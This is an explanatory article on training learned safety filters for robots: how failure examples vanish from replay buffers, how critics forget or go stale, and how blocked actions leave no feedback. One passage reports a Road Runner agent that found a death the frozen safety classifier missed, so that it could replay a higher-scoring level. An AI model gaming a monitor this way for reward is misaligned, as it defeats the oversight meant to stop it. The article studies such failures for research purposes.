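# Keeping Failure Examples in the Training Data of a Learned Safety Controller

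## Learned safety controllers and the data that train them

A learned safety controller is software that checks the actions another program chooses for a machine and replaces those likely to cause an accident. Engineers use one when nobody can specify in advance which actions are dangerous. The machine is usually a robot or vehicle, often a simulated one, though the same idea now extends to language-model agents. The controller relies on a neural network that must learn from records of the kinds of accidents it is meant to prevent. Its training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error using a numerical signal.

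### A robot that can fail

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to play a touchdown game. In one simulated version, two of these robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2-by-3-metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The *state* is the situation at one instant. In this game, it consists of 62 numbers that give the positions, orientations and velocities of both players. An *action* is what the robot does next. It consists of twelve numbers, each a small change in the target position of one leg joint. On the real robot, the onboard computer picks a new action 50 times a second. A *policy* is a rule that turns a state into an action, and the *task policy* is the rule for doing the task, which here is scoring. An *episode* is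 one game from start to finish. A *failure* is an event the designer wants never to happen. The three failures in this game are the fall, the boundary crossing and the collision.

A failure is easy to detect but much harder to predict. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but full braking can no longer stop it in time, so its state is irrecoverable. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), defines the failure set as the states the machine must never enter, and a safe set as states from which some course of action keeps the machine out of the failure set for good. A safety controller has to step in before the machine leaves the safe set, but no sensor measures where the boundary of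 that set lies.

### One decision, step by step

The controller has three parts. The *safety critic* is a learned function that scores how likely, or how close, failure is after a given state and action. The filter rule compares that score with a threshold. The *recovery policy* supplies a replacement action that steers away from failure. Together they form a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if the critic scores it as unsafe. Wang and colleagues call roughly the same parts the monitor, intervention scheme and fallback policy.

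Suppose the Go2 is running for the line while its opponent closes in from the left. The task policy proposes twelve joint changes, and the critic scores them together with the current state. If the score clears the threshold, the motors receive the proposal unchanged. If it doesn't, the filter that Wu and colleagues use searches, in a fixed number of small steps, for the nearest action that the critic scores as safe. If the search finds none, the recovery policy takes over. The cycle repeats every fiftieth of a second.

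Simpler filters skip the search and switch. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, wrote the rule for a critic Q that estimates risk, with ε as the highest risk the designer will tolerate:

If Q(s, a) ≤ ε, execute the task policy's action a. Otherwise, execute the recovery policy's action.

A switching filter interferes as rarely as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can make a machine jerk back and forth when the task policy keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested a simulated quadruped against disturbances chosen by a second network trained to make it fail. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe every time with a filter that made small corrections, 38% of the time with a switching filter and 16% of the time with no filter.

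The recovery policy usually comes from the critic as well. Thananjeyan and colleagues train theirs to pick actions with low estimated risk, while Oh and colleagues take the action with the highest safety score. An error in the critic can therefore both let a dangerous action through and lead to a bad replacement. In most of their tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the filter had already handed control to the recovery policy when failures happened.

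### Critics that estimate a probability

One kind of safety critic estimates the probability that the machine will fail at some later point if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained such critics for a simulated walking robot, a robot hand and a small navigation game. Recovery RL adopted the same equation:

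Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 if it isn't. If s is a failure, the factor (1 − c) sets everything to its right to zero, because the episode ends there. Otherwise, the score depends on E, the average score one step later, taken over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the policy may choose in them. The discount factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1 and shrinks the score with each step of delay. With γ at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a fall that is certain to happen in exactly one second scores 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.6. If γ were exactly 1, the score would be the probability of ever failing.

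Training applies this equation to recorded steps. For each step, the program computes the right-hand side from the network's current estimate for the next state, then adjusts the network to move the left-hand side towards it. The value is 1 at the failure itself, and high scores spread backwards from there through the record, step by step, to states well before the fall.

How the robot acts on those scores depends on the threshold, ε. In the navigation game of Srinivasan and colleagues, a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, but random disturbances make it risky to cross. The agent took the long way round when ε was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when ε was 0.2.

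In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) estimate a probability without the recursion. They label each recorded state of a simulated Go2 by whether the episode was cut short within the next H steps, and train the critic to predict that label. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and its filter tended to intervene too much.

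### Critics that estimate a distance

The other kind of critic uses a graded measure called the margin, g(s), which is positive while the machine is clear of failure and negative once it has failed. Wu and colleagues define the Go2's margin as the smallest of its distances to the ground, the field boundary and the opponent. The critic estimates the smallest margin the robot will have from now on. A positive score is how close the robot will come to failing, and a negative score means it will fail.

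That smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest one still to come. Oh and colleagues express this as follows, if one leaves out the disturbances:

Q(s, a) = min{ g(s), V(s′) }

V(s′) is the score of the next state, assuming the robot acts as safely as it can from there on. The equation is correct but a poor basis for training. If the robot is standing still, the next state is the same as the present one, and the equation reduces to V = min{g, V}. Every V at or below g satisfies this, so a network that starts with a score far too low could keep it forever.

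Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed that a discount makes such scores learnable, and tested it on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Later work has carried the method to much larger robots. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that scores the policy the robot actually follows. Again without disturbances, it is:

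Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), E[ Q(s′, a′) ] }

Rao and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. If it stops, the score is the present margin. If it continues, the score is the smaller of the present margin and the expected later score. For the robot standing still, V = g is now the only solution.

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true smallest margin, so researchers commonly raise γ during training. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it from 0.9 to 0.99 in a baseline for a humanoid robot. The paper's own method uses many future steps in each update, because a one-step update passes information about a fall back only one step at a time.

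A probability critic can be trained using only a yes-or-no record of failure. Someone has to define a margin to train a distance critic, but that critic can then learn something from near misses.

### Why both need failures

If the records contain no failures, c is 0 on every line, and a probability critic that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies its equation exactly. Its training error is zero, so further training doesn't change it. The critic rates every action as safe, and the filter passes them all.

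The distance critic's errors are harder to notice because safe records contain many different margins, so its scores vary and look sensible. But all those margins are positive, and taking minimums and averages of positive numbers never produces a negative one. The car one metre from the curb also has a positive margin, and only a recorded crash can teach the critic that the car's true score is below zero. Without one, the critic can learn how near the curb is, but not when it is too late to brake.

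Thananjeyan and colleagues measured how much the failures matter in a simulated task where a robot arm must pull out one block without toppling the others. They normally pretrained the critic and recovery policy on 20,000 recorded steps that included failures. Performance was still good with 1,000 steps but dropped markedly with fewer. Skipping pretraining hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and recovery policy afterwards. These results come from one simulated task, so the 1,000-step figure is not a general guide.

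Researchers also have to produce the failures. For the block task, the team guided the arm to its target and then added random noise to the controls to make toppling likely. In the navigation tasks, they drove the agent toward the nearest obstacle. Chen and colleagues' humanoid already walked well, so they disturbed it at the start of each episode to collect unsafe cases.

### The replay buffer and exploration

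The records go into a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. Each entry typically holds a state, an action, the next state and either the failure flag or the margin. Training draws small random batches from the buffer, so it can use the record of a single fall many times.

A program that learns *on-policy* uses only recent data from its current policy, while one that learns *off-policy* can use anything in the buffer, including data from policies it discarded long ago. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) explains why off-policy learning suits critics that take the action as an input. Learning a score for the state alone would require data from a policy that already acts as safely as possible, and nobody has that policy at the start. A score for the state and action together can be learned from any recorded action, good or bad, because safe behaviour only has to begin at the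 next step.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that old data can mislead a safety critic. The buffer may contain random actions from the start of training, and a careful action can then look dangerous only because a reckless one followed it. They therefore trained their critic on a second, smaller buffer of recent episodes, collected with the critic's own filter switched on. These episodes match the robot's current behavior, but they contain fewer failures if the filter works.

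*Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, to learn their consequences. A robot that never explores collects data only on its usual actions. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states, and they encouraged such visits in a setting where failures were tolerable. They rewarded the policy for varying its actions and favoured actions with an estimated risk just under the threshold, where a scoring error is most likely to change the decision. Another way to explore is to add random noise to the actions.

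Early in training, the robot fails often, so failure examples are plentiful. As the task policy improves and the filter stops more of the dangerous actions, failures become rarer. If one episode in ten ends in failure, 10,000 episodes add 1,000 failures to the buffer; at one in a thousand, they add ten. As the share of failures shrinks, a critic that predicts "safe" every time fits the new data better. Ju and colleagues describe how the training data can then drift towards safe examples and the critic can forget kinds of failure that it used to recognise.

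## How failures vanish from the data and are forgotten

When failures become rare, a safety critic can go wrong in three ways. *Scarcity* means the replay buffer holds few failures or none. *Forgetting* means the critic once predicted a danger correctly but no longer does, because later training overwrote what it learned. *Staleness* means the buffer still holds failures, but they no longer resemble the ones the current policy would produce.

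If the Go2 from the touchdown game has never collided with an opponent coming from behind, its critic has had no chance to learn that danger. This is scarcity. If the critic used to rate sharp turns as dangerous and now rates them as safe, it has forgotten. If every fall in the buffer happened at walking pace and the robot now sprints, the falls are stale. Collecting more failures relieves scarcity and replaying old ones can prevent forgetting, but only new failures help against staleness.

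### How a buffer runs out of failures

A replay buffer that holds the latest 500 episodes drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the buffer holds 500p failures on average, and the chance that it holds none is (1 − p)^500.

| Failure rate per episode, without action noise | Average number of failures in the buffer | Chance that the buffer holds none |
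| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100 | practically zero |
| 2% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a task policy's failure rate falls from 20% to 0.2%, the buffer holds an average of one failure for the critic to learn from, and more than a third of the time it holds none. At 0.02%, failures occur about 5,000 episodes apart and each stays in the buffer for only 500, so the buffer usually holds none.

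Rare kinds of failure disappear sooner. Suppose 2% of episodes fail, and 5% of the failures are collisions and the rest are falls. Collisions then happen in 0.1% of episodes, and the buffer holds no collision 61% of the time, even though it almost always holds several falls.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured such a decline in the video game Pong. A person watched a program learn to play and labelled every action that would have led to a failure. At first, one observation in 166 was a failure example. After about 200,000 frames, once the program had learned to avoid the danger, roughly one in 100,000 was. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting 120 failure examples took about four hours at the early rate and would have taken 110 days at the later one.

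Knowing that failures happen doesn't help if the model that scores actions has never seen what causes them. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) has a one-step example with two actions. The safe action earns a reward of 0 and does no harm. The unsafe action earns 1 and has a true cost of 1, but no such event was in the data, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both. The program picks the action with the highest value of

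reward − β · predicted cost

where β is a penalty weight that rises for as long as real harm continues. The unsafe action scores 1 − β · 0 = 1 however large β becomes, and the safe action scores 0. The penalty therefore grows without limit while the program keeps choosing the unsafe action.

Even a full buffer can have gaps. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a common training method in which the recovery policy alone collects the data. In its example of a robot handling a bag, that policy may never grasp the bag. The critic then learns to estimate well how far the recovery policy can stay from failure, but it learns little about dragging the bag along the table, the kind of action the task policy will propose.

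### Why a network forgets and a lookup table doesn't

An empty buffer would do little harm if the critic kept its old scores. A lookup table would keep them, because it has a separate entry for every pair of state and action, and training changes only the entries for pairs in the current records. If the robot never returns to a dangerous state, the entries for that state stay the same. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016) contrasts lookup tables with neural networks to explain why the networks return to old mistakes.

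A neural network has no separate entries. All its scores depend on the same weights, so a training step on one state also shifts the scores of others. A critic with a single weight w is enough to see the effect. Let it score a position x on a hill as w · x, with a cliff edge at x = 1. Training has brought w to 0.9, so the edge scores 0.9, close to the correct value of 1. Now the failures drop out of the buffer, and every remaining record comes from halfway up the hill, at x = 0.5, where the correct score is 0. Each training step changes the weight as follows, with a step size of 1:

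w ← w − (w · x − 0) · x = 0.75 · w

After ten steps, w is about 0.05, and so is the score at the edge, though none of the records in those steps came from the edge. In a table, the same steps would have lowered only the entry for the halfway point and left the edge at 0.9. If half the records had still come from the edge, they would have raised w again, and it would have settled at 0.8.

A real network has thousands of weights or more and can fit both places at once, but only while the records include both. The shared weights are also the reason to use a network, because they let it evaluate states missing from the records, whereas a table would need a failure in every dangerous state.

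A bigger buffer mostly delays the problem. Lipton and colleagues note that even if training samples evenly from everything the program has recorded, the states its policy now avoids shrink to a tiny share. A hundred failures in the first 500 episodes make up 20% of the data, but only 0.1% after 100,000 episodes with no further failure.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, have since proposed a general way to measure forgetting. They train a learner for a number of steps on examples drawn from its own predictions. These examples contain nothing new, so if the predictions change on average, the learner has lost information. They proved that exact Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, loses no information. Gradient training, the stepwise adjustment of weights used in nearly all networks, does lose information, even when the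 data come from an unchanging source. In their regression experiments, networks trained most efficiently with moderate forgetting, because with too little they adapted slowly. Eliminating forgetting is therefore probably the wrong aim for a critic that still has to learn.

### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues tested a deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates the total future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They invented a simple game for the test, called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starting each episode somewhere in the middle half. Every turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus a random nudge of about the same size. The reward is the player's position, so it is higher further to the right. A player who goes past either end falls off, which counts as the failure and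 ends the episode.

The player can solve this game with a one-line rule, moving left above some threshold and right below it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling, but with further training it collapsed into moving right from every position and began falling again. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. On the hill, reward increases to the right, so once the falls are gone from the data, no remaining example contradicts the idea that further right is always better. A large penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the falls.

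The second task was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The program can fail in four ways, since the pole can fall to either side or the cart can run off either end of the track. A perfect policy would never drop the pole, but the DQN settled into failing at a constant rate.

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to failure within a fixed number of steps. It is a safety critic for states alone, and it learns from its own stores of dangerous and safe states. It doesn't block any actions. Instead, it lowers the value that the DQN learns for an action leading to state s′, which becomes (leaving out the discount):

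r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here r is the reward, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, with λ at 40 and a horizon of five steps, every program with a fear model permanently stopped falling within 14 episodes.

Cart-Pole needed a longer horizon. With a short one, some runs survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave probabilities of 0.1 to 0.5, which gave the DQN an earlier signal. Lipton and colleagues then used a horizon of 20 steps, and the DQN with the fear model far outperformed the plain DQN.

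They also proved that this caution lowers the average reward by at most λ · ε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, and the fear model is perfect.

The experiments support forgetting as a likely cause of the DQN's failures, but they don't isolate its effect. The fear model preserves examples of old dangers and also adds an early warning that the plain DQN never had. The warning seems to matter, since replaying failures more often did not improve the DQN. A simpler possible cause in Cart-Pole is that a DQN takes some random actions to explore, and a few of those could drop the pole.

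### The Pong test

Saunders and colleagues ran a test that separates forgetting from random action choice. In Pong, they counted it as a failure when the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. This is harmless in the ordinary game, but it was an easy danger to define. A person blocked such moves for about the first four hours, and then a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over.

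For comparison, the team let another copy of the program fail after the person stopped watching, and penalized it for each failure. The penalty was larger than the maximum reward for a whole game, so failing was never worthwhile. The failure rate dropped but levelled off above zero.

The program, A3C, gives every action a probability and then draws one at random, so it might have learned that a move was bad and still made it occasionally by chance. To test this, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a program that had mastered Pong attempted a failing move while the classifier was in place to block it. They ran it with and without random choice, and with learning switched on and off. The table gives attempted failures per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

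| How the program chose its actions | Learning on (rate 0.0001) | Learning off (rate 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, by its own probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The failures came mainly from the continuing changes to the network rather than from random choice of moves. With learning on, removing the random choice raised the failure rate more than sixfold, from 0.012 to 0.079. Setting the learning rate to zero cut the failure rate to a quarter with random choice still in place, and to zero without it. A further measurement fits this explanation: after the program had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a failing move kept wandering between one in a billion and 0.3. At the low end the program would practically never make the move, but at 0.3 it soon would, and the penalty would then train it to avoid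 the move again.

Setting the learning rate to zero stops every kind of change, though, so the test doesn't separate forgetting from other instabilities of training. It also preserves whichever version of the network existed at that moment, and the probability varied so widely that another moment might have given a worse result. The test covered only one toy danger. A3C learns only from its latest steps and keeps no replay buffer, so a program with a buffer should forget later.

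### When old failures stop matching new ones

Freezing a critic would prevent forgetting, but the critic can then become outdated. In the same study, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to block deaths on the first level of Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases the player's bird. They trained it only once, so it could not forget anything.

For a long time, deaths were rare. But the program had an incentive to die, because a well-timed death let it repeat the first level and earn more points there than on the second. After 16 million frames, it found a way to die that the classifier didn't catch. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited for the coyote. The position didn't look like the examples in the training data, and the death rate climbed almost to that of a program with no supervision.

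Wrong labels in the training data were partly to blame. The death rate was 0.005 per frame without supervision and 0.002 with the original classifier. After the team spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, the rate fell to 0.0001.

In Road Runner, the old examples made a new danger look safe. Srinivasan and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which reckless early data goes stale and makes a safe action look dangerous.

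### Bursts in adaptive control

Control engineers encountered a version of this problem, which they call *bursting*, decades ago. An *adaptive controller* estimates unknown properties of a machine, such as its friction, while the machine is running, and adjusts its commands to match. When the controller works well, the machine runs smoothly and its signals hardly vary. These signals contain little information about the unknown properties, so the estimates can drift without any visible effect. Then something changes, the controller acts on its bad estimates, and the machine becomes unstable for a while. Its signals swing violently, which provides enough information to correct the estimates, and the machine runs smoothly again until the cycle repeats.

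In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), the control theorist Brian Anderson traced bursting to signals that don't vary enough. "Persistency of excitation" means that signals keep varying enough to determine every unknown. As a remedy, he suggested feeding in signals that mix many frequencies. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), he still listed bursting among the flaws that justified practitioners' distrust of adaptive control.

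Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, analysed the mechanism with a simple model:

y = w · θ + d

The controller estimates a property θ from the signal w and the output y = θw + d, where d is a small disturbance it can't measure. Suppose the true θ is 2, and while the signal is weak, w is 0.01 and d is 0.03, so y is 0.05. These measurements fit θ = 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and a reasonable algorithm will drift toward that value while its prediction error shrinks. When w jumps to 1, the controller predicts an output of 5, but the actual output is about 2. Tsakalis proved that, for a wide class of algorithms, an arbitrarily small disturbance is enough to cause such a burst of error. The worst burst doesn't shrink with the disturbance, because its size depends on the range of possible values of θ and the strength of the signal.

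A partial remedy is a dead zone, in which the controller stops updating whenever its error is small. This resembles the zero learning rate in Pong, and it works for a machine whose properties stay fixed. But if the true θ drifts while updates are paused, the frozen estimate becomes wrong again. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to such a drift. A dead zone therefore helps with something like forgetting but not with something like staleness.

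*MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) addresses the drift in moving horizon estimation, which repeatedly re-estimates a system from a window of recent data, much as a critic trains on a buffer. In a simulation with long uninformative stretches, the standard method's estimate of a parameter diverged, and its other errors grew whenever informative data arrived. The paper's remedy is to tie the estimate to a fixed initial guess instead of the latest estimate.

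In both adaptive controllers and safety critics, success removes the data that would reveal an error, but the errors arise differently. Disturbances push an adaptive controller's few estimates away from their correct values, while a safety critic's network can forget a danger through changes to its shared weights, even without a disturbance.

### Direct tests from 2025 and 2026

Few experiments directly measure forgetting in a safety critic. A clean experiment would set aside a fixed set of recorded failures and have the critic rescore them periodically as new failures become rarer. Ju and colleagues argue that critics can forget but didn't measure it. Other recent work has measured whether a program can still do an old task, or whether it breaks a safety limit after a change.

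*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the role of the buffer. The researchers trained a simulated car on four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each, starting with perpendicular parking. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, lost the first skill as soon as training moved on to diagonal spaces. SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a buffer of one million records, kept it until about step 1.25 million.

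That timing is consistent with the buffer losing its older records. The buffer filled up at step one million, when half its records came from perpendicular parking, and from then on new records replaced the oldest. By step 1.25 million, the share from perpendicular parking was down to a quarter, and it would reach zero at 1.5 million. So the skill began to fade while a quarter of a million of those records remained. Running the test with other buffer sizes would be a stronger check.

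When the team mixed the four tasks at random, the programs did about as well on each as programs trained on that task alone, so a lack of network capacity didn't cause the forgetting. The team also tried PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. At best, this improved the result only from −0.904 to −0.764, on a measure where zero means no loss on old tasks.

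In one benchmark from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm does a series of tasks next to a coffee mug that it mustn't tip over. The task changes every two million steps, but the rule about the mug stays the same. Violations by CPO, an algorithm designed to respect safety limits, spiked when the arm moved from a faucet task to a button task. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the algorithm had forgotten the limit.

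An unfamiliar task could cause such a spike without any forgetting, since the arm may never have learned which of the new movements endanger the mug. But CPO had another spike when the button task returned, after the arm had already practised it for two million steps, and forgetting explains that spike better. A variant of elastic weight consolidation that also penalised violations avoided the spikes, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so the arm may have had fewer chances to knock over the mug.

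The same team also measured forgetting in a simulated running robot that repeatedly loses a leg and gets it back. Their score compares the reward lost on returning to an earlier condition with the reward gained by training in it. CPO scored 0.588 and plain PPO 0.242. Mixing old records into PPO's training led to the least forgetting, with a score of 0.173, but it also cut the final reward from about 2,079 to 505. Nolle and colleagues explain that on-policy algorithms work poorly with replay because the old records come from outdated policies and may be a poor guide to improving the current one.

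These experiments all switch abruptly from one condition to another. A safety critic usually faces a slower change, as its task policy improves and failures become rarer over thousands of episodes. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no one has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between old and new tasks. The parking and robot results therefore can't be used to predict how quickly a critic would forget a danger under gradual change.

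## What goes unseen when the controller blocks an action

A safety critic can have too few failures to learn from even while the task policy keeps proposing dangerous actions. When the safety filter replaces a proposed action, the machine carries out the replacement, and the replay buffer records the result. Suppose the Go2's task policy proposes a sharp turn at full speed, the critic scores it as unsafe, and the filter makes the robot brake instead. If the robot stays upright, the new record shows that braking was safe in that state, but not whether the turn would have caused a fall or won the game.

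### Which mistakes leave a record

A proposed action is dangerous here if the robot would fail after taking it, even with the filter working normally from the next step on. Suppose the task policy proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the filter misjudges 55.

| | Harmless proposals (900) | Dangerous proposals (100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter allows | 850, recorded as safe | 5, recorded as failures |
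| Filter blocks | 50, outcome unknown | 95, outcome unknown |

The critic can learn from the five failures but not from the 50 needless blocks, because the buffer holds no outcomes for blocked actions. Nor can anyone tell from the records how many blocks were needless. If all 145 blocked actions had been harmless, the buffer would hold the same 850 safe outcomes and five failures.

Training on such records can raise the critic's risk estimate when a wrongly allowed action ends in a failure, but it can't correct an estimate that is too high, because a blocked action has no outcome to record. The blocked action's score can still drift, since all the scores depend on the same weights, but the records can't show whether the new score is more accurate. They don't confirm the 95 correct blocks either, so if the critic forgets one of those dangers, the first sign may be an accident.

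Filling in the bottom row requires trying the blocked actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) labels each proposed action by what happens when a backup policy takes over after it, then groups similar situations and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell cannot block the dangerous actions in a cell without also blocking the harmless ones. If 180 of the 900 harmless actions share a cell with a dangerous one, such a filter must block at least 20% of the harmless actions to block every recorded dangerous action.

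That minimum depends on how well the filter's input separates safe situations from dangerous ones. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of turning camera images into an input for the filter. The design with the lowest minimum also blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Some needless blocks therefore come from information missing from the filter's input, and trying more of the blocked actions wouldn't remove them.

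### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this kind of one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, after a model in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992). Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner either tastes or discards each one. It is a mistake to taste a rotten apple or discard a good one, but the learner only finds out about the apples it tastes. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give spam filtering as an everyday example. Users often don't check the messages a spam filter removes, so the filter gets no feedback on them. Allowing an action corresponds to tasting an apple, so a safety filter gets no feedback on the actions it blocks.

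The journal version, *Apple tasting* by Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), relates the model to one with full feedback that counts wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections. Suppose a learner with full feedback would make at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. The three researchers showed how to convert it into a randomised apple taster. According to Raman and colleagues, the expected number of mistakes over T apples is then at most

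M₊ + 2 · √(T · M₋)

If M₊ is 5 and M₋ is 4, the limit is nine mistakes with full feedback and 405 with apple-tasting feedback over 10,000 apples. Nearly all of the increase comes from wrong rejections.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that, with probability p, the learner tastes an apple it would normally discard. This adds at most p · T tastes of rotten apples. The learner repeats each mistaken rejection about 1/p times before a taste reveals the mistake, so it discards about M₋/p good apples in total. The sum of these two numbers is smallest, at 2 · √(T · M₋), when p = √(M₋/T). In the example, p is 2%, and the learner tastes up to 200 rotten apples and discards about 200 good ones. For a robot, random tasting means varying the action after the filter has decided, because the filter can still block a change made earlier.

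The number of mistakes also depends on what the learner is looking for. If only one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything and will find that kind after a single mistake. If only one kind is good, the learner must keep tasting apples that are probably rotten or risk discarding the good kind every time. Raman and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes in this second case grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, although one mistake would be enough with full feedback. In this model, a learner therefore makes more mistakes when looking for one harmless action among dangerous ones than when looking for one dangerous action among harmless ones.

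Almost all earlier apple-tasting algorithms made random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* provides the first widely applicable deterministic learner, though it still has to taste apples to find out whether they are good. Its number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to √(L · T · log T), where L measures the complexity of the set of rules that might be true.

A robot's situation differs from apple tasting in two ways. In the apple tasting model, tasting a rotten apple and wasting a good one are equally bad, whereas a robot's fall is usually much worse than a needless stop. New apples also keep arriving whatever the learner does, but a robot that blocks every step towards a doorway never sees the next room, so one wrong block can hide a whole region.

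### A safe region that shrinks

Missing feedback can make a controller steadily more cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting anything. The agents started with recorded demonstrations, some that reached the goal and some that broke the rules on purpose. Each agent used these to estimate a safe set that limited where it would explore, and updated the estimate after every new episode.

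In the simplest task, steering around a block, agents with fewer than 125 demonstrations never earned a reward. A task with a narrow passage needed at least 50 demonstrations. In a third task, where the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, none of the demonstration counts tested gave a reliable policy.

Quessy and colleagues traced the failures to a feedback loop. An agent with few demonstrations often missed the goal. Those episodes shrank its safe set, which raised the predicted penalty for exploring, so the agent didn't go as far and missed the goal again. After 50 updates, the safe set had almost vanished. The agent predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed where it started.

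The team's remedy, called *optimistic forgetting*, is to delete some records. Every 25 episodes, the program drops the latest batch from the buffer if its return, scaled to a common range, is below 0.5. With this rule, 25 demonstrations were enough for the first task, and the third became learnable with 125. The rule only works if some of the original demonstrations reach the goal.

The experiment isn't a pure case of apple tasting, because the loop began with missed goals rather than wrongly blocked actions. But blocking kept the loop going, because an agent that never leaves its start can't collect the successes that would enlarge its safe set. The remedy could also harm a safety critic, because episodes with collisions can score low too, and the program may then delete the failures the critic needs.

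### Confidence about untried actions

A controller can also make the opposite mistake and treat actions it has never tried as safe. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* examines this in a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A *control barrier function* is a safety score that a filter uses to limit how quickly the machine may approach failure.

The critic behind this filter trained in a *world model*, a network that predicts in compressed form what the robot's cameras will see after an action. If only the recovery policy acts in the world model, the critic learns little about the actions the task policy proposes. This does little harm in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the critic only has to guide its own policy. Common remedies deliberately keep the critic's scores for untried actions low, without making them accurate. But a filter compares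 many actions near the proposed one, so it needs accurate scores.

The paper's solution is to let the task policy act in about half of the imagined practice episodes. At the start of each eight-step episode, the program chooses the task policy or the recovery policy with equal probability.

The team tested the result on a real arm performing a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets without a filter. With the mixed buffer, the filter removed the dangerous part of the motion, and the arm slid the bag along the table. With only the recovery policy's data, the arm moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials, more than with the mixed buffer. This is direct evidence for mixing, but the test was small, with ten runs shown per method.

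The same paper reports a larger improvement, from 38% to 80% safe lifts, when a filter that makes small corrections replaces a switching filter. Both filters use the same critic, so this improvement doesn't measure the effect of mixing. Neither filter allowed a spill, but the switching filter stalled in 62% of trials and the correcting one in 20%.

Mixing lets the critic train on imagined spills, but the world model first had to learn what leads to a spill. The team trained it on 735 recorded runs, which included random actions and a human operator's exploratory actions. They had also trained the task policy on both safe and unsafe grasps so that the filter would have errors to correct. The method assumes that the task policy stays fixed. If the policy kept learning, its old actions in the buffer would no longer reflect its current behaviour.

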